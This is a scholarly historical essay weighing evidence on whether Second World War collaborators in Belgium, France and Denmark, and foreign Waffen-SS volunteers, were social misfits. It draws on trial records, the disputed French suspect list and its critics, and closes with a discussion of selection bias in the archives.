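The defendants' own words support the finding. Sax reports in *'t Was voor ons ideaal* that only 5 of the 326 cited anti-communism in their defence, although it later became a favourite explanation among veterans. Their wartime letters mixed Flemish and Nazi ideas and expressed great faith in Hitler. But the letters and other private papers came from only 47 people, and committed believers may have been more likely to write about politics.

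Sax concluded from these papers that collaborators and their former friends broke with each other, and that collaborators then moved deeper into their own circle. In Amsterdam, Damsma and Schumacher found that more friendships survived. The break Sax describes also came after the decision to collaborate, so it is not evidence that collaborators were isolated beforehand.

According to De Haan and Romijn, Robby Van Eetvelde found ideological as well as opportunistic motives even among the Flemish helpers of the German security police.

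### Does marginality rise where a movement has weak roots?

Many Flemish collaborators came from a political milieu that existed long before the invasion. Some Flemish nationalists had worked with the German occupier during the First World War, and De Haan and Romijn note that the choice made in 1940 often originated in that earlier generation's experience. *Greep naar de macht* (De Wever, 1994) reports that the VNV had about 25,000 members on the eve of the Second World War, a third of them secret. The party did not attract only outcasts, since its first secret members were a small group of prominent, wealthy citizens who wanted to support it anonymously.

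The VNV had 41,293 members in early 1942. De Wever thinks the newcomers included both old sympathisers and people who hoped the party would find them a job. In February 1941 its leader had ordered every member to recruit at least one more that month, starting with their own family. The pattern is the same in Sax's files, where a considerable share of the ideological collaborators had belonged to a movement before the war and family often played a part in their choice.

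The French-speaking Rex was less firmly established. It won 21 of the 202 seats in the lower house in 1936 but only four in 1939. If weak roots leave a movement with more marginal recruits, armed collaborators in French-speaking Belgium should have been worse off than those in Flanders. De Wever cites Flore Plisnier's study of these men, *Ils ont pris les armes pour Hitler* (2008), and earlier research on Flemish volunteers for the Eastern Front as evidence that military collaborators came mainly from the lower classes. The two language groups look alike in class, but this is a rough measure that doesn't show whether the men had criminal convictions or broken careers.

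Conviction rates didn't differ sharply between the regions either. Flemish courts pronounced 57 percent of the convictions in Dhondt and Huyse's sample, and Flanders had about half the population, so its share of convictions was 1.1 times its share of the population. For Wallonia the ratio was 0.8. Collaboration seems to have been only somewhat rarer in Wallonia, so even if a movement's roots matter a great deal, the difference between the two regions may be too small to reveal the effect.

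Within Flanders, the collaborators who acted only for personal reasons were socially weaker than the sample as a whole, as the local-roots idea predicts. This finding is partly circular, because Sax assigned people to that group for motives such as unemployment and lack of money. A fairer test would compare how many people in each of her groups came from a nationalist family or belonged to a nationalist club before 1940, and how many had a criminal record by then.

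A more extreme case is Eupen and Malmedy, two eastern districts that Belgium gained from Germany after the First World War and Germany re-annexed in 1940. Final purge entries there came to 32 and 19 per 1,000 inhabitants respectively, against 2.5 in Flanders. Like the German minority in Denmark, people there had ties to Germany that long predated the occupation. When collaboration is that common, it is much harder to attribute to a fringe of misfits, though one cannot tell from the purge figures what kind of people the collaborators were.

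## France, from party members to criminal auxiliaries

In July 1940 the French parliament gave full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain, whom the public credited with saving France at Verdun in 1916. His government, based in Vichy, chose to collaborate with Germany, so French people who helped the occupier could tell themselves they were obeying a lawful and popular leader. If Christiansen was right about group resistance in Denmark, this should have drawn a wider range of people into collaboration, at least in the early years.

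Economists have tested Pétain's influence by comparing the home towns of about 95,000 suspected collaborators. Historians have used police and court files to study far fewer people in more detail. Many of these people were drifters, fugitives from forced labour or criminals.

### The army's list of suspects

*Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2023) takes its names from a 2,106-page list that French military intelligence is thought to have compiled in 1944–45. Each entry gives a suspect's name and address, and usually the type of collaboration. Some add a birthplace, age or occupation. According to an opening note, the people on the list needed a thorough investigation, so the list, like the index to the Dutch archive, is evidence of suspicion rather than guilt.

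The list's origins are disputed. In a working paper of December 2020, Cagé and colleagues credit Colonel Paul Paillole, whom they describe as the head of army intelligence at the end of the war. They report that the list disappeared, resurfaced in 1997 at the trial of the former Vichy official Maurice Papon and disappeared again, but that Paillole gave a copy to a museum curator before he died in 2002. Several French historians object that Paillole had left his post by the end of 1944, that nothing shows he created the list, and that no archive holds it. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) reproduces their objections in translation in a blog post also titled *Heroes and Villains*.

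The number of names also fell, from 97,242 in Cagé and colleagues' draft of May 2020 to 95,314 in their December version. Duplicates probably explain this 2 percent difference, because the December version merged the entries of people who appeared under more than one organisation. Some entries cover a whole family, so the 95,314 entries represent at least 95,943 people.

The table shows some of the larger groups. The RNP was a party that Marcel Déat founded in 1941.

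| Group | Names on the list |
|---|---:|
| RNP | 17,968 |
| Milice | 15,404 |
| PPF | 9,403 |
| Gestapo | 5,274 |
| German intelligence service | 3,092 |
| Economic collaboration | 1,550 |

These numbers are a poor guide to the groups' real sizes. The French special services collected names from the press, informants, interrogations and seized papers, according to Chemins de mémoire's *Germans, auxiliaries and collaborators*, and seized papers could add thousands of names at once. In 1943 a raid captured a PPF membership file, and in March 1944 agents abducted a local RNP leader and took all his documents. Cagé and colleagues believed that the 1943 raid had yielded the name of every PPF member. The historians reply that the party had 40,000 to 50,000 members, so the list includes only about a fifth of them. Economic collaborators make up 1.6 percent of the list, an even smaller share than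 among the Belgian convictions.

### From Verdun to Vichy

The Verdun study depends on how the French army recruited and deployed its infantry. In 1914 most regiments drew their men from a particular district, so Cagé and colleagues could link each of France's 34,947 municipalities to one or more regiments. The Battle of Verdun lasted from February to December 1916, and Pétain commanded there from 26 February to 1 May. He had regiments replaced after a few days at the front, before their losses became too heavy. The commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, chose which regiments to send based on what the army needed elsewhere, not on the politics of the men's home towns.

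Timing therefore largely determined whether a town's regiment served under Pétain or under his successors. About 93 percent of municipalities raised men for regiments that fought at Verdun, and 57 percent for regiments that fought there under Pétain. Towns whose regiments served under Pétain had voted much like the others in 1914. Cagé and colleagues found that these towns had about 7 percent more listed collaborators per head than other towns in the same department, the main unit of French local government, after allowing for earlier population and votes.

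Their explanation is that veterans of Verdun had their neighbours' trust and shared in Pétain's glory. As he moved towards authoritarian politics, the veterans had reasons to follow him, and their example made his views respectable at home. Election results fit this account. Pétain attacked communism in a newspaper interview just before the second round of the 1936 election, and between the two rounds these towns swung about seven percentage points further from left to right than others did.

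Several checks support the result. In Cagé and colleagues' online appendix, serving at Verdun under other generals made no clear difference, nor did serving at the Marne, at the Somme, or under Ferdinand Foch, another celebrated marshal. When they compared only towns close to the border between two recruiting districts, the difference rose to about 10 percent. When they replaced the disputed list with names from American wartime intelligence and from a French volunteer force on the Eastern Front, they still found a difference of 6 or 7 percent.

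The breakdown by type of collaboration is less secure. In the draft of May 2020, the overall difference was 5 percent. It appeared mainly in parties loyal to Pétain and in armed groups with roots in veterans' associations, and it came from collaborators who were veterans themselves. By December the effect was similar across fascist parties, German forces, the Milice and economic collaboration. In the summary deposited with their data in 2023, Cagé and colleagues add that it spread beyond the veterans. A result that changes this much between drafts may depend on choices in the analysis. The list also has only one economic collaborator for every 22 municipalities, which leaves few cases to compare.

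### Mixed regiments and missing names

By 1916 the regiments were no longer very local. The historians Gelman quotes studied infantrymen of the class of 1914 who had enlisted at the Châteauroux recruiting office and died before the end of 1916. Only 10 percent of them were serving in the town's own regiment, the 90th, when they died. Of the regiment's dead from the same class, only 10 percent had enlisted at Châteauroux. The class of 1914 had not yet begun its military service when the war broke out, so the slightly older men already in the garrison were probably more local.

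Cagé and colleagues replied that mixing the regiments shrinks the measured difference between the towns, so the true effect must be larger than their estimate. Gelman accepts that this holds on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration. But a smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from chance. If researchers still find a clear difference, it is more likely to be exaggerated or even in the wrong direction. Other differences between the regions can also more easily outweigh the real effect.

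The list is a bigger problem. It has an average of 2.42 names per municipality, and figures in the appendix imply that more than half of municipalities had none. Because zero has no logarithm, Cagé and colleagues added 1 to every count, so going from no names to one counts as a doubling. If one in ten of the towns without a name had gained one, the average logarithm for those towns would have risen by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, the size of the whole effect.

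Gelman points out that the 7 percent could therefore reflect who got onto the list rather than who collaborated. One captured file from a party's regional office could add names from many towns. The gap between France's two zones is hard to interpret for the same reason. The part that Vichy governed directly until late 1942 had about 6 percent fewer names per head than the rest. People there may have had fewer chances to work for the Germans, as Cagé and colleagues suggest, or the intelligence services may have known less about them.

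Most of the checks use the same list, so they cannot remove this doubt. The alternative names help more, though American intelligence may have relied on some of the same French sources. Gelman also cites David Weakliem, who found only weak evidence that service under Pétain had increased the number of collaborators. The study's case for Pétain's influence is not firm.

### What a town's veterans can explain

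If the study is right, some collaborators came from one of the most respected groups in France, its war veterans. About three million of the 6.4 million French veterans joined an association between the wars. They had the comradeship and public honour that Sartre thought collaborators lacked. Joseph Darnand, who led the Milice, had belonged to La Cagoule, a violent far-right network, but he was hardly an outcast. He fought at Verdun in a regiment under Pétain's command, received a medal from him in 1918 and won further decorations fighting the Germans in 1940.

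The comparison still cannot show what kind of people the collaborators were. If one town had 100 collaborators and a similar town had 107 because of its veterans, the veterans' influence would explain seven of the 107. Those seven could be respected citizens while the other 100 were drifters, or they could be drifters whom a respected neighbour had persuaded. A soldier who was 20 at Verdun was 48 in 1944, so the many younger recruits can only have felt the battle's influence indirectly.

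The list allows one rough test of whether individuals were uprooted. Cagé and colleagues found that 14.7 percent of the listed people with a known birthplace had moved away from it, compared with an estimated 16.4 percent of the population in the 1931 census, a ratio of 0.9. Collaborators therefore do not seem to have been unusually likely to have left home. However, many entries give only one place, which the researchers assumed was the birthplace. They checked this assumption against military records from two departments, but if it often fails elsewhere, the true share of movers is higher.

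### Who joined the parties

Local studies give a more direct view of party members. Jankowski cites research on the Nord, the Somme, the Var and the Côte-d'Or, which found varying mixtures of workers, lower-middle-class people and the unemployed among collaborators. In Ille-et-Vilaine, Brittany, many collaborators and many resisters were shopkeepers. These findings rule out a purely bourgeois movement, but they cannot show whether any group was over-represented without a comparison with the local population.

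The PPF's membership in Marseille changed greatly during the occupation. Jankowski had studied the city for *Communism and Collaboration* (1989), his book on the local PPF leader Simon Sabiani. Before the war, the party's members there came from identifiable ethnic groups, occupations and neighbourhoods. In early 1943, Vichy began sending whole groups of young men to work in Germany under a compulsory labour scheme, the STO. Joining a collaborationist party normally brought an exemption, so young men joined the PPF in large numbers. Many were workers or unemployed, and they had little in common except their fear of being sent away. Perhaps a third of the Milice's members in Marseille also joined to avoid the STO.

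As in Denmark, the later recruits seem to have been worse off than the earlier ones. But the STO threatened ordinary young men as well as drifters, so someone who joined to get an exemption need not have been a failure. The unemployed may have been especially exposed to it because they had no employer to protect them. Jankowski thinks that marginal people soon took over the Marseille PPF, and he quotes a study of the Ariège, in the Pyrenees, that found a "sub-proletariat" among the Milice's shock troops. Neither description includes a count of earlier convictions or periods without work.

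These recruits showed little political belief. In Marseille, PPF members who had joined to escape the STO tried to avoid meetings, and one got his name removed from the party's lists. A former prostitute who had joined with her lover said they had "PPF ideas" but could not say what these were. When the court pressed her, she said they had wanted to eat at a restaurant linked to the party. Trial files from Orléans and Rennes also point mainly to personal motives such as money, revenge or ambition.

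Belief was far more common in Sax's Flemish files. The parties' histories may explain part of the contrast. Flemish collaborators could draw on an older nationalist movement, but the RNP was founded during the war. The PPF dated only from 1936 and probably lost many of its original members during the war. This fits the idea that a movement with weak roots attracts more marginal recruits.

Defendants' pleas may also explain some of it, since a man who claimed he had joined only to avoid deportation could present himself as another victim of the Germans. Jankowski warns that such claims need caution, though he often found them plausible and witnesses sometimes supported them. He also had evidence that did not come from defendants. In July 1944 the prefect of Indre-et-Loire, the state's chief official in that department, reported that members of the PPF's action squads had joined for 3,500 francs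 a month and extra food coupons.

### The criminals who worked for the German police

Criminals were most prominent among the auxiliaries of the German police. In Paris, a gang under Pierre Bonny and Henri Lafont worked for the Gestapo from the rue Lauriston. According to Jankowski, many of its operators already had convictions for theft, embezzlement, assaulting police officers or vagrancy. In Marseille, men who hunted Jews and fugitives from the STO for German rewards also routinely blackmailed and robbed them.

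The Germans could offer such men protection from the French police, which mattered less to a clerk or a carpenter. One black marketeer who had just left prison spent almost every day drinking with a former fellow inmate who had escaped. The escapee had stopped worrying about the police because, as his friend put it, he had "more powerful protectors". Criminals also knew how to find people in hiding and sell stolen goods. Their need for protection and their skills explain why they would gather in this role, but don't imply that collaboration in general attracted them.

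The evidence is mostly descriptive. Jankowski does not say what share of the rue Lauriston gang had earlier convictions, and the gang was only one of many groups that worked for the German police. Officials also used the word "gangster" loosely. The prefect of Indre-et-Loire applied it to the Milice and the PPF because of their robberies during the occupation, so the label is not evidence that their members had criminal records before then. After the liberation, people made the same complaint about some members of the Resistance forces.

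Some criminals did work for the Resistance. One Marseille gang leader joined the attack on the local PPF headquarters during the liberation, and some guides charged refugees enormous sums to cross the mountains. A few black marketeers and blackmailers joined the first maquis, the armed bands in the hills, but most soon found the life too hard. One man's record before the war would not have predicted his changes of side. He joined a maquis in the Hautes-Alpes in March 1943, left to form a gang of thieves, escaped twice after the maquis captured him and finally betrayed his former comrades to the Germans.

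### Could it have been an accident?

Louis Malle's film *Lacombe, Lucien* raised a different objection to the marginality thesis. Lucien ends up with the collaborators only because a punctured bicycle tyre leaves him outside their headquarters after curfew. If such accidents decided who collaborated, even a complete account of people's backgrounds would explain very little.

Jankowski tested this idea on the men who fled the STO, because they had the same reason to join either side. Chance clearly influenced where they ended up. Resistance recruiters and collaborationists both approached young men they overheard complaining in cafés. In the Vaucluse, a farm servant persuaded his two brothers-in-law to hide in the mountains. A BBC broadcast warning that a third of the Marseille police would be deported led one policeman to join the Milice.

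But Jankowski calls accident "at best a seductive half-truth". He thinks it explains how a frightened man met a recruiter but not what the man did afterwards. Most people who fled the STO did not join the maquis. In the Jura about half of the conscripts fled and perhaps a fifth of those joined, or a tenth of all conscripts. Around Toulouse a fifth fled and a quarter of those joined, or a twentieth of all conscripts. Those who did join usually adapted to military discipline and fought, whereas the PPF recruits in Marseille did as little as they could. Jankowski concludes that resisters had at least a vague sense of a common, long-term interest, while collaborators thought only about their immediate escape.

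This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. A man in the hills depended on his comrades for food and safety, while a PPF member could carry a party card and still live at home. Months of living so differently could have produced the difference in commitment, even among men who had started out alike. The Communist resistance itself complained in June 1944 that large groups of maquisards seemed more interested in waiting for better days than in driving out the Germans.

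Jankowski's better evidence is about the groups people belonged to before they took sides. Socialists, army officers, railway workers, teachers and scouts rebuilt their old networks inside the Resistance. In Clermont-Ferrand, three professors from the exiled University of Strasbourg led the local branch of one movement, and colleagues and students filled several others. Of 298 people arrested in Marseille for agitation against Vichy or the Germans between July 1940 and December 1941, only 16 were unemployed. Jankowski found far fewer such networks among collaborators, although the prewar PPF in Marseille and the veterans' associations behind parts of the Milice are exceptions. The contrast is plausible but hard to measure, because he has no matching count of collaborators' clubs, unions or jobs.

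Resisters have been called misfits too. Emmanuel d'Astier de la Vigerie, who had led the resistance movement Libération, later said that only maladjusted people could be resisters. Jankowski disagrees, but the remark suggests that people easily apply the label to any small group that breaks with its neighbours.

### Where Sartre's description fits

Sartre's contrast between working-class resisters and bourgeois collaborators has little support. Members of the bourgeoisie were over-represented in the Somme resistance. They also made up 30 of the 31 regional commissioners who took over at the liberation, and 141 of the 173 lay members in a sample from the Christian resistance group Témoignage chrétien.

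His idea of people without a place in society also doesn't fit the bankers who approached the Germans on their own initiative, or the people who took ordinary jobs with the occupier. In Marseille, about a third of the French employees of the Organisation Todt, which built fortifications for the Germans, had signed on because they needed work. Many were taxi drivers and chauffeurs, who had a trade but few customers because of the war.

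Whether party members were social misfits depends on when they joined. The prewar PPF in Marseille had roots in particular communities, whereas Sartre described collaborators as drifters. Some wartime recruits do fit his description, but others were young men who did not want to go to Germany.

The auxiliaries of the German police best fit Sartre's comparison of collaboration with crime, since many were already criminals. But he thought such people were looking for a society that would accept them, and the men of the rue Lauriston already belonged to a criminal world where they had partners and customers. The Germans gave them money and kept the French police away.

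## Volunteers in German uniform

According to *Germanic and Western European Volunteers in the Waffen-SS* (Christensen, Poulsen and Smith, 2023), between 45,000 and 50,000 men from the countries the SS called "Germanic" joined the Waffen-SS. About half of them were Dutch and some 10,000 were Flemish, while Denmark and Norway each supplied about 6,000. Most of the Danes fought on the Eastern Front, and about a third of them died. Klüwer writes that after the war people generally described the Danish volunteers as habitual criminals, Nazis and misguided youths.

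### Twelve thousand applicants, six thousand soldiers

The SS chose among its volunteers, so the men who served were only some of those who were willing. Christensen, Poulsen and Smith report in *The Danish Volunteers in the Waffen SS* that the Waffen-SS admitted about 6,000 of about 12,000 Danish applicants. At first it wanted Nazis who were physically fit and could document their "Aryan" ancestry. It also barred men with a criminal record.

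After Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, the SS created national legions, among them Frikorps Danmark and Legion Norge. The legions did not apply the strict physical requirements, and recruits did not formally have to be Nazis. Christensen, Poulsen and Smith explain in *Legion Norge* that too few men had joined under the old rules. Some of those interested could not meet the requirements, and many wanted to serve with their own countrymen.

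Selection of this kind can make soldiers look more ordinary than applicants. Suppose that 14 percent of the accepted Danes had an earlier conviction and, to use an invented figure, 30 percent of the rejected ones did. Since the SS accepted about half, 22 percent of all applicants would have had one. Many of the rejected men may simply have been unfit, but if the SS rejected more men with convictions than it accepted, figures on soldiers understate how marginal the applicants were.

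The ban on convicted men worked badly. Klüwer found that quite a few had got into the Waffen-SS, and that some who were rejected were told to try the navy, which had looser rules. Physical standards also fell as losses mounted. If later recruits came from worse backgrounds than earlier ones, this could be because the SS had become less selective, even if the same sort of men were applying.

The trial files also leave out the men who died. About 2,000 of the 6,000 Danes in the Waffen-SS did not survive, and Danish courts sentenced some 3,300 former soldiers, including men from other German forces. If committed Nazis were more likely to die, for example because they joined earlier and served longer, the trial files contain too few of them.

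### What 700 judgments show

Klüwer studied 700 of an estimated 3,000 judgments on Danes in German military service. He took roughly equal numbers of men from the Waffen-SS (361) and the regular army, navy and air force (366), with 27 men counted in both groups. He does not explain how he picked the cases within each group.

For each case, the chief public prosecutor had received a transcript of two to five pages that summarised the charge, the defendant's background and his explanation, and gave the sentence. Klüwer could therefore record the same facts for every man, including his age, occupation, earlier convictions, Nazi memberships and stated motive. The transcripts are much quicker to read than full case files, but most of what they contain about motives and service came from the defendants themselves.

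The even split gives the regular forces far too much weight. Their recruits were perhaps a tenth of the Danes in German uniform but make up half of the sample. The German minority accounts for 196 of the 700 men, or 28 percent, which is close to its share of all the volunteers.

This weighting matters for criminal records. In Klüwer's sample, 19 percent of the men had an earlier conviction serious enough for the criminal register. He quotes 14.2 percent for soldiers from Christiansen's study of convicted collaborators. Both figures could be right if, for example, 13 percent of the Waffen-SS men and 25 percent of the others had a conviction. An even mixture would then give 19 percent, and nine Waffen-SS men to every one of the others would give 14.2. Such a gap is plausible because the navy accepted men whom the SS would not. The two studies may also have counted convictions differently.

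About 7.2 percent of all Danish men had a conviction. The rate among the soldiers was about 2 times as high on Christiansen's figure and 2.6 times on Klüwer's. An advertisement for recruits in June 1941 asked for men aged 17 to 40, so comparing the soldiers with men of the same age would probably raise the ratio, while comparing them with townsmen would lower it. On either figure, more than four in five soldiers had no earlier conviction, so the postwar image of a band of criminals was wrong about most of them.

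The soldiers were also less often criminals than other convicted Danes. Klüwer reports that Christiansen's figure for everyone convicted was 23.1 percent. One likely reason is the ban on convicted men. Another is that service at the front briefly had official approval. In July 1941 the War Ministry allowed army personnel to join Frikorps Danmark, and in the spring of 1942 the government declared that a man ready to risk his life for his convictions always deserved respect. The government did both under German pressure, and many Danes disagreed. When the corps came home on leave in the autumn of 1942, its men got into fights with people in Copenhagen.

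Christiansen's idea of group resistance would predict fewer misfits where an act had some public backing. Comparing convictions in the two halves of Klüwer's sample would help to show whether that backing mattered. Official approval centred on Frikorps Danmark, but the ban on recruits with criminal records covered the whole Waffen-SS. If the ban was the main reason few volunteers had records, records should also be rare in the other Waffen-SS units.

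Klüwer reports how severely the courts punished different occupational groups, but not how many men belonged to each. For the men's backgrounds he relies on Christiansen, who found that most volunteers were working class, as were most Flemish ones, and that skilled workers were heavily over-represented among them. This fits the thesis poorly, because a skilled worker had completed an apprenticeship and had a trade, although he could still be out of work when he enlisted.

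Danish career officers fit one part of the thesis better, because they lost public respect overnight when the Germans invaded. Erik Lærum, an air force captain who later joined the Waffen-SS, remembered cyclists shouting abuse at him when he wore his uniform in the days after the invasion. The army presented Frikorps Danmark as a chance to restore the officers' honour. But Lærum was still a convinced Nazi when he published this account 15 years later, and he had reason to prefer wounded pride as an explanation for joining. Other officers suffered the same humiliation without joining the Germans. Only nine of Klüwer's 700 men had been professional officers or NCOs.

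### The reasons men gave in court

Many of the defendants described lives that match the image of the misfit. A large group said they had enlisted because of problems at home. Some had just divorced or lost a close relative. Others had a drinking problem or had grown up in a children's home, and a few said they had joined in order to die. One boy of 17 joined the navy in late 1944 after his family turned him out, and the court took account of his damaged upbringing and depression. Other men cited unemployment. One had struggled to find steady work in his trade after being convicted in September 1943, and the judges accepted that this had pushed him into German service.

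Another 9 percent said they had joined mainly for adventure. Many air force volunteers had dreamed of becoming pilots, though most ended up on the ground. A wish for adventure isn't a sign of marginality, since a man with a job and plenty of friends can be bored. One dentist went to the Eastern Front to study and treat jaw fractures.

As in the Dutch files, these explanations are weak evidence because the defendants had a stake in how they explained themselves. The Danish penal code required judges to consider an offender's social circumstances and motives, so defendants had reason to mention hardship. Admitting to Nazi beliefs was risky. One volunteer who still called himself a Nazi after the war received four years in prison for one year of service.

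The table gives Klüwer's average sentences for the main stated motives. The average for the whole sample was 22.8 months.

| Stated motive | Average sentence in months |
|---|---:|
| Support for Nazism | 33.4 |
| Anti-communism | 26.5 |
| Money or unemployment | 23.9 |
| Duty to the fatherland | 20.2 |
| Influence of propaganda | 19.5 |
| Pressure or coercion | 18.6 |

The differences between motives are a less reliable guide to what a defendant should say than they seem. Klüwer found that stated motive had no statistically significant effect on sentences overall. Men who pleaded poverty received no lighter sentences than average. Of the 73 who cited duty, 68 belonged to the German minority, whose members generally received shorter sentences.

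Hardship seems to have helped defendants only in particular cases, and even these can be hard to interpret. Klüwer mentions a man who joined the Waffen-SS in May 1941 and received only 12 months because the court believed unemployment was his only motive. He cites the same file for a volunteer who received 12 months because he had worked only as a medic. If these were the same man, his unemployment may have had little to do with the short sentence.

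Even without accurate statistics, defendants had reason to choose their words carefully. In the summer of 1945 the courts were giving even minor offenders four years, and newspapers attacked lenient judges. Some men said that recruiters had got them drunk and had them sign papers. Others, who had been working in Germany, said they had to choose between the army and a concentration camp. Klüwer notes that such stories were hard to disprove and that no documents show systematic forced recruitment of this kind.

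The best sign that defendants hid their politics is how few admitted to them. About half of the Danes in the Waffen-SS belonged to the DNSAP, according to Christensen and colleagues. If Klüwer's 361 Waffen-SS men were typical, about 180 of them were party members. Yet so few gave Nazism as their reason for enlisting that, despite a seven-month gap in sentences, he could not show statistically that the courts treated them more harshly than the anti-communists. A party member could have enlisted because of a divorce or a debt, but it is hard to believe that political conviction played so small a part among so many members.

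Wartime letters are better evidence, since the writers were not pleading with a judge. Per Sørensen, a Dane who later commanded a regiment, wrote to his parents from an SS officer school in the winter of 1942. He wondered, after visiting an asylum, why anyone kept the patients alive, and he admired the order and cleanliness of the Dachau concentration camp. Christensen and colleagues found several other Danish volunteers who identified with Nazi values in their letters. But the SS gave its soldiers political lessons, so a letter from a training school does not show what the writer believed when he applied.

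### Nazis before they enlisted, or afterwards

Party membership is easier to check than motive, but it matters when a man joined the party. Christensen and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the Danish volunteers were Nazis in a broad sense, counting men close to the movement as well as DNSAP members. Some of these men became Nazis only after enlisting.

In September 1941 an official letter claimed that 98 percent of the men in Norway's Legion Norge were National Socialists, which Christensen and colleagues regard as somewhat exaggerated. They also cite the historian Svein Blindheim, who found that fewer than half of the Norwegian volunteers had belonged to Nasjonal Samling (NS) before the war. Many joined the party after the war began or while the legion was training in Germany. A trial file that listed such a man only as a party member would make him look like a long-standing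 believer, when he may have joined along with the rest of his unit.

Men who joined the party first found company there and a route into the SS. *Forført til landsforræderi* describes how the SS secretly recruited young Danes in the summer of 1940, and the DNSAP leader Frits Clausen authorised party leaders to help. A recruit found through the party had at least one social network. Klüwer adds that the DNSAP was at first reluctant to lose its fittest men because it wanted them at home for a possible seizure of power.

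By the last years of the war, the party's members had a different reason to enlist. Their neighbours harassed them and they were increasingly isolated, and joining the Waffen-SS was a way out of Denmark. These late volunteers may well have been lonely and unpopular when they signed up, but, like the apprentice Jens, they had become so because of their politics.

### Gutmann's hundred officers

The historian Martin Gutmann's *Debunking the Myth of the Volunteers* (2013) examines Swiss, Swedish and Danish volunteers in the officer corps of the Waffen-SS. Gutmann calls it a myth that they were lower-class outsiders with criminal tendencies or unstable minds. He used records from 19 archives to compile detailed biographies of 100 men and incomplete information on another 200.

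He found well-educated men, nearly all of whom had wanted a radical reorganisation of Europe before they joined. They saw both the Soviet Union and liberal Britain and America as threats to European civilisation. In his earlier dissertation, *Fighting for the Nazi New Order* (2011), he describes them as well integrated into prewar society. Franz Riedweg had belonged to a student league for European unity at the University of Bern before he moved towards fascism. He rose to head the SS office that recruited and trained "Germanic" volunteers.

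Gutmann developed the argument in a 2017 book. Roche (2020) writes in *Review of Martin Gutmann, 'Building a Nazi Europe'* that some of the men had already held influential posts in universities, government, industry or the armed forces. Many regretted that their countries had stayed out of the First World War, and Roche suggests that some might have found a less unsavoury outlet in running a colony if they had been born in an imperial power. They were adventurers in a sense, but not outcasts. Most also believed that the war against the Soviet Union was just, as did many other Swedes, Swiss and Danes when it began. Such men could sympathise with Germany's war in the east without being cut off from their societies, although fighting for Germany was a much bigger step.

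This evidence about belief is stronger than the statements in Danish courts, because Gutmann could draw on what the men had done and written before the war. But their profile depends heavily on how he chose them. Roche quotes him describing the hundred as the "most influential and high-ranking" volunteers from the neutral countries. A man with little schooling, a drinking problem and several convictions was unlikely to reach that level in any army. Gutmann's group had passed through every stage of SS selection, in which the SS rejected many applicants, chose some soldiers for officer training and promoted a few of those.

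A hundred men is also a small number compared with the 6,000 Danes who served. The 200 with incomplete records might be more ordinary, since successful officers tend to leave more records. Gutmann's claim that the men had strong character calls for particular caution, because his sources include assessments by SS superiors, who judged character by their own standards.

The education of Gutmann's hundred should be compared with that of officers in the Danish, Swedish and Swiss armies, who were also better educated than the average man. If the two groups were equally educated, the SS had attracted a normal group of military leaders. If Gutmann's hundred were better educated, intellectuals were over-represented at the top. In either case, we would still know little about the privates.

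Gutmann's study shows that the misfit label does not apply to all the volunteers and fits the influential ones worst. This is compatible with Klüwer's figures, since Frikorps Danmark could have had educated officers and many skilled workers as well as twice the usual share of men with a criminal conviction.

Some volunteers did become outsiders inside the SS. Roche describes how German superiors harassed the foreigners and refused to treat them as equals. Janz (2026) similarly found that recruiters courted men from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as "Germanic brothers," but the SS then kept them on the margins of its command. A veteran's bitter account of rejection may therefore reflect only how the Germans treated him after he enlisted, not his place at home before the war.

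## What the records leave out, and what they agree on

Gutmann's hundred officers had to get past a recruiter and several rounds of promotion before a historian could study them. Everyone in these records passed through similar filters. A person had to be willing to help the Germans, a party or unit had to accept him, and he had to stay. After the war the authorities had to find, charge and convict him. An archive then had to keep his file, and a historian had to choose it. Each step excluded some people, rarely at random.

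### Who dropped out, and when

These wartime losses could distort the picture in either direction. Willing people who knew nobody in a party were less likely to join one, so members will look better connected than sympathisers. Some recruiters, including the Waffen-SS, rejected men with a criminal record, so the collaborators they accepted look more respectable than the full pool of applicants. But the Germans also recruited desperate people. The historian Tanja Penter notes in *Collaboration on Trial* (2005) that local policemen in occupied Soviet territory had often been Soviet prisoners of war.

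Departures could also skew membership lists in either direction. In Denmark, they left the DNSAP's final list short of salaried employees, whereas a party that expelled its thieves would look more respectable than the people it had recruited.

The gaps that arose in the records after the liberation mostly make collaborators look poorer and less successful than they were. Martin Dean writes in *Where Did All the Collaborators Go?* (2005) that many collaborators in Eastern Europe fled with the Germans, and that the authorities mostly caught "the smaller fish". Prosecutors tended to avoid complicated cases, which helped many economic collaborators escape trial. In court, well-off defendants could usually find better lawyers and more respectable witnesses. The main exception is that prosecutors often pursued leaders, who were seldom poor.

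Archives and historians narrow the selection further. Belgian prosecutors closed many of the milder cases to researchers. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum holds more than 600 trial records from Ukraine, but it chose them for their connection to the Holocaust, and most of the defendants were policemen. A clerk or mining engineer who worked for the Germans is much less likely to appear there. Historians who pick the most colourful files will also overrepresent gangsters.

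### How selection changes the ratio

A simple rule describes the effect on an over-representation ratio:

observed ratio = true ratio × relative chance of being recorded

The last term is the group's chance of ending up in the record, divided by the average chance for all collaborators.

Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, 300 of them poor, in a country where 30 percent of comparable people are poor, so the true ratio is 1. The courts convict 20 percent of the poor members and 10 percent of the others, or 60 poor people and 70 others. Poor people make up 46 percent of those convicted, so the observed ratio is 46 / 30, or about 1.5. The rule gives the same result, because the average chance of conviction is 13 percent and 20 / 13 is about 1.5. A historian who had only the court files would wrongly conclude that the movement had attracted the poor.

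A marginal movement can also look ordinary. Suppose another party recruits 1,000 people, 200 of them with a criminal record, in a country where 10 percent of comparable people have one. The true ratio is 2. The party expels some of these 200 and others drift away, so only 20 percent of them remain at the end, compared with 45 percent of the other recruits. The final list contains 40 people with a record and 360 without. The share with a record is now 10 percent, the same as in the population, so the observed ratio is 1.

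The chances multiply at each step. If poor collaborators are twice as likely as others to be caught and, once caught, 1.5 times as likely to be convicted, they are three times as likely to appear in the court files. If recruiters had been only a third as likely to accept poor volunteers, the errors would cancel out and the files would match the pool of willing people by accident.

### Wrong dates, missing comparisons and useful excuses

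Even a complete list of collaborators can mislead if the information about them is wrong. Occupation is the clearest example. A job found through the party can hide an earlier failure, as in the Norwegian party's files from 1944. Postwar files can have the opposite problem. A teacher who lost his post for collaborating and then worked as a farmhand would look like an unskilled worker in a file from 1947.

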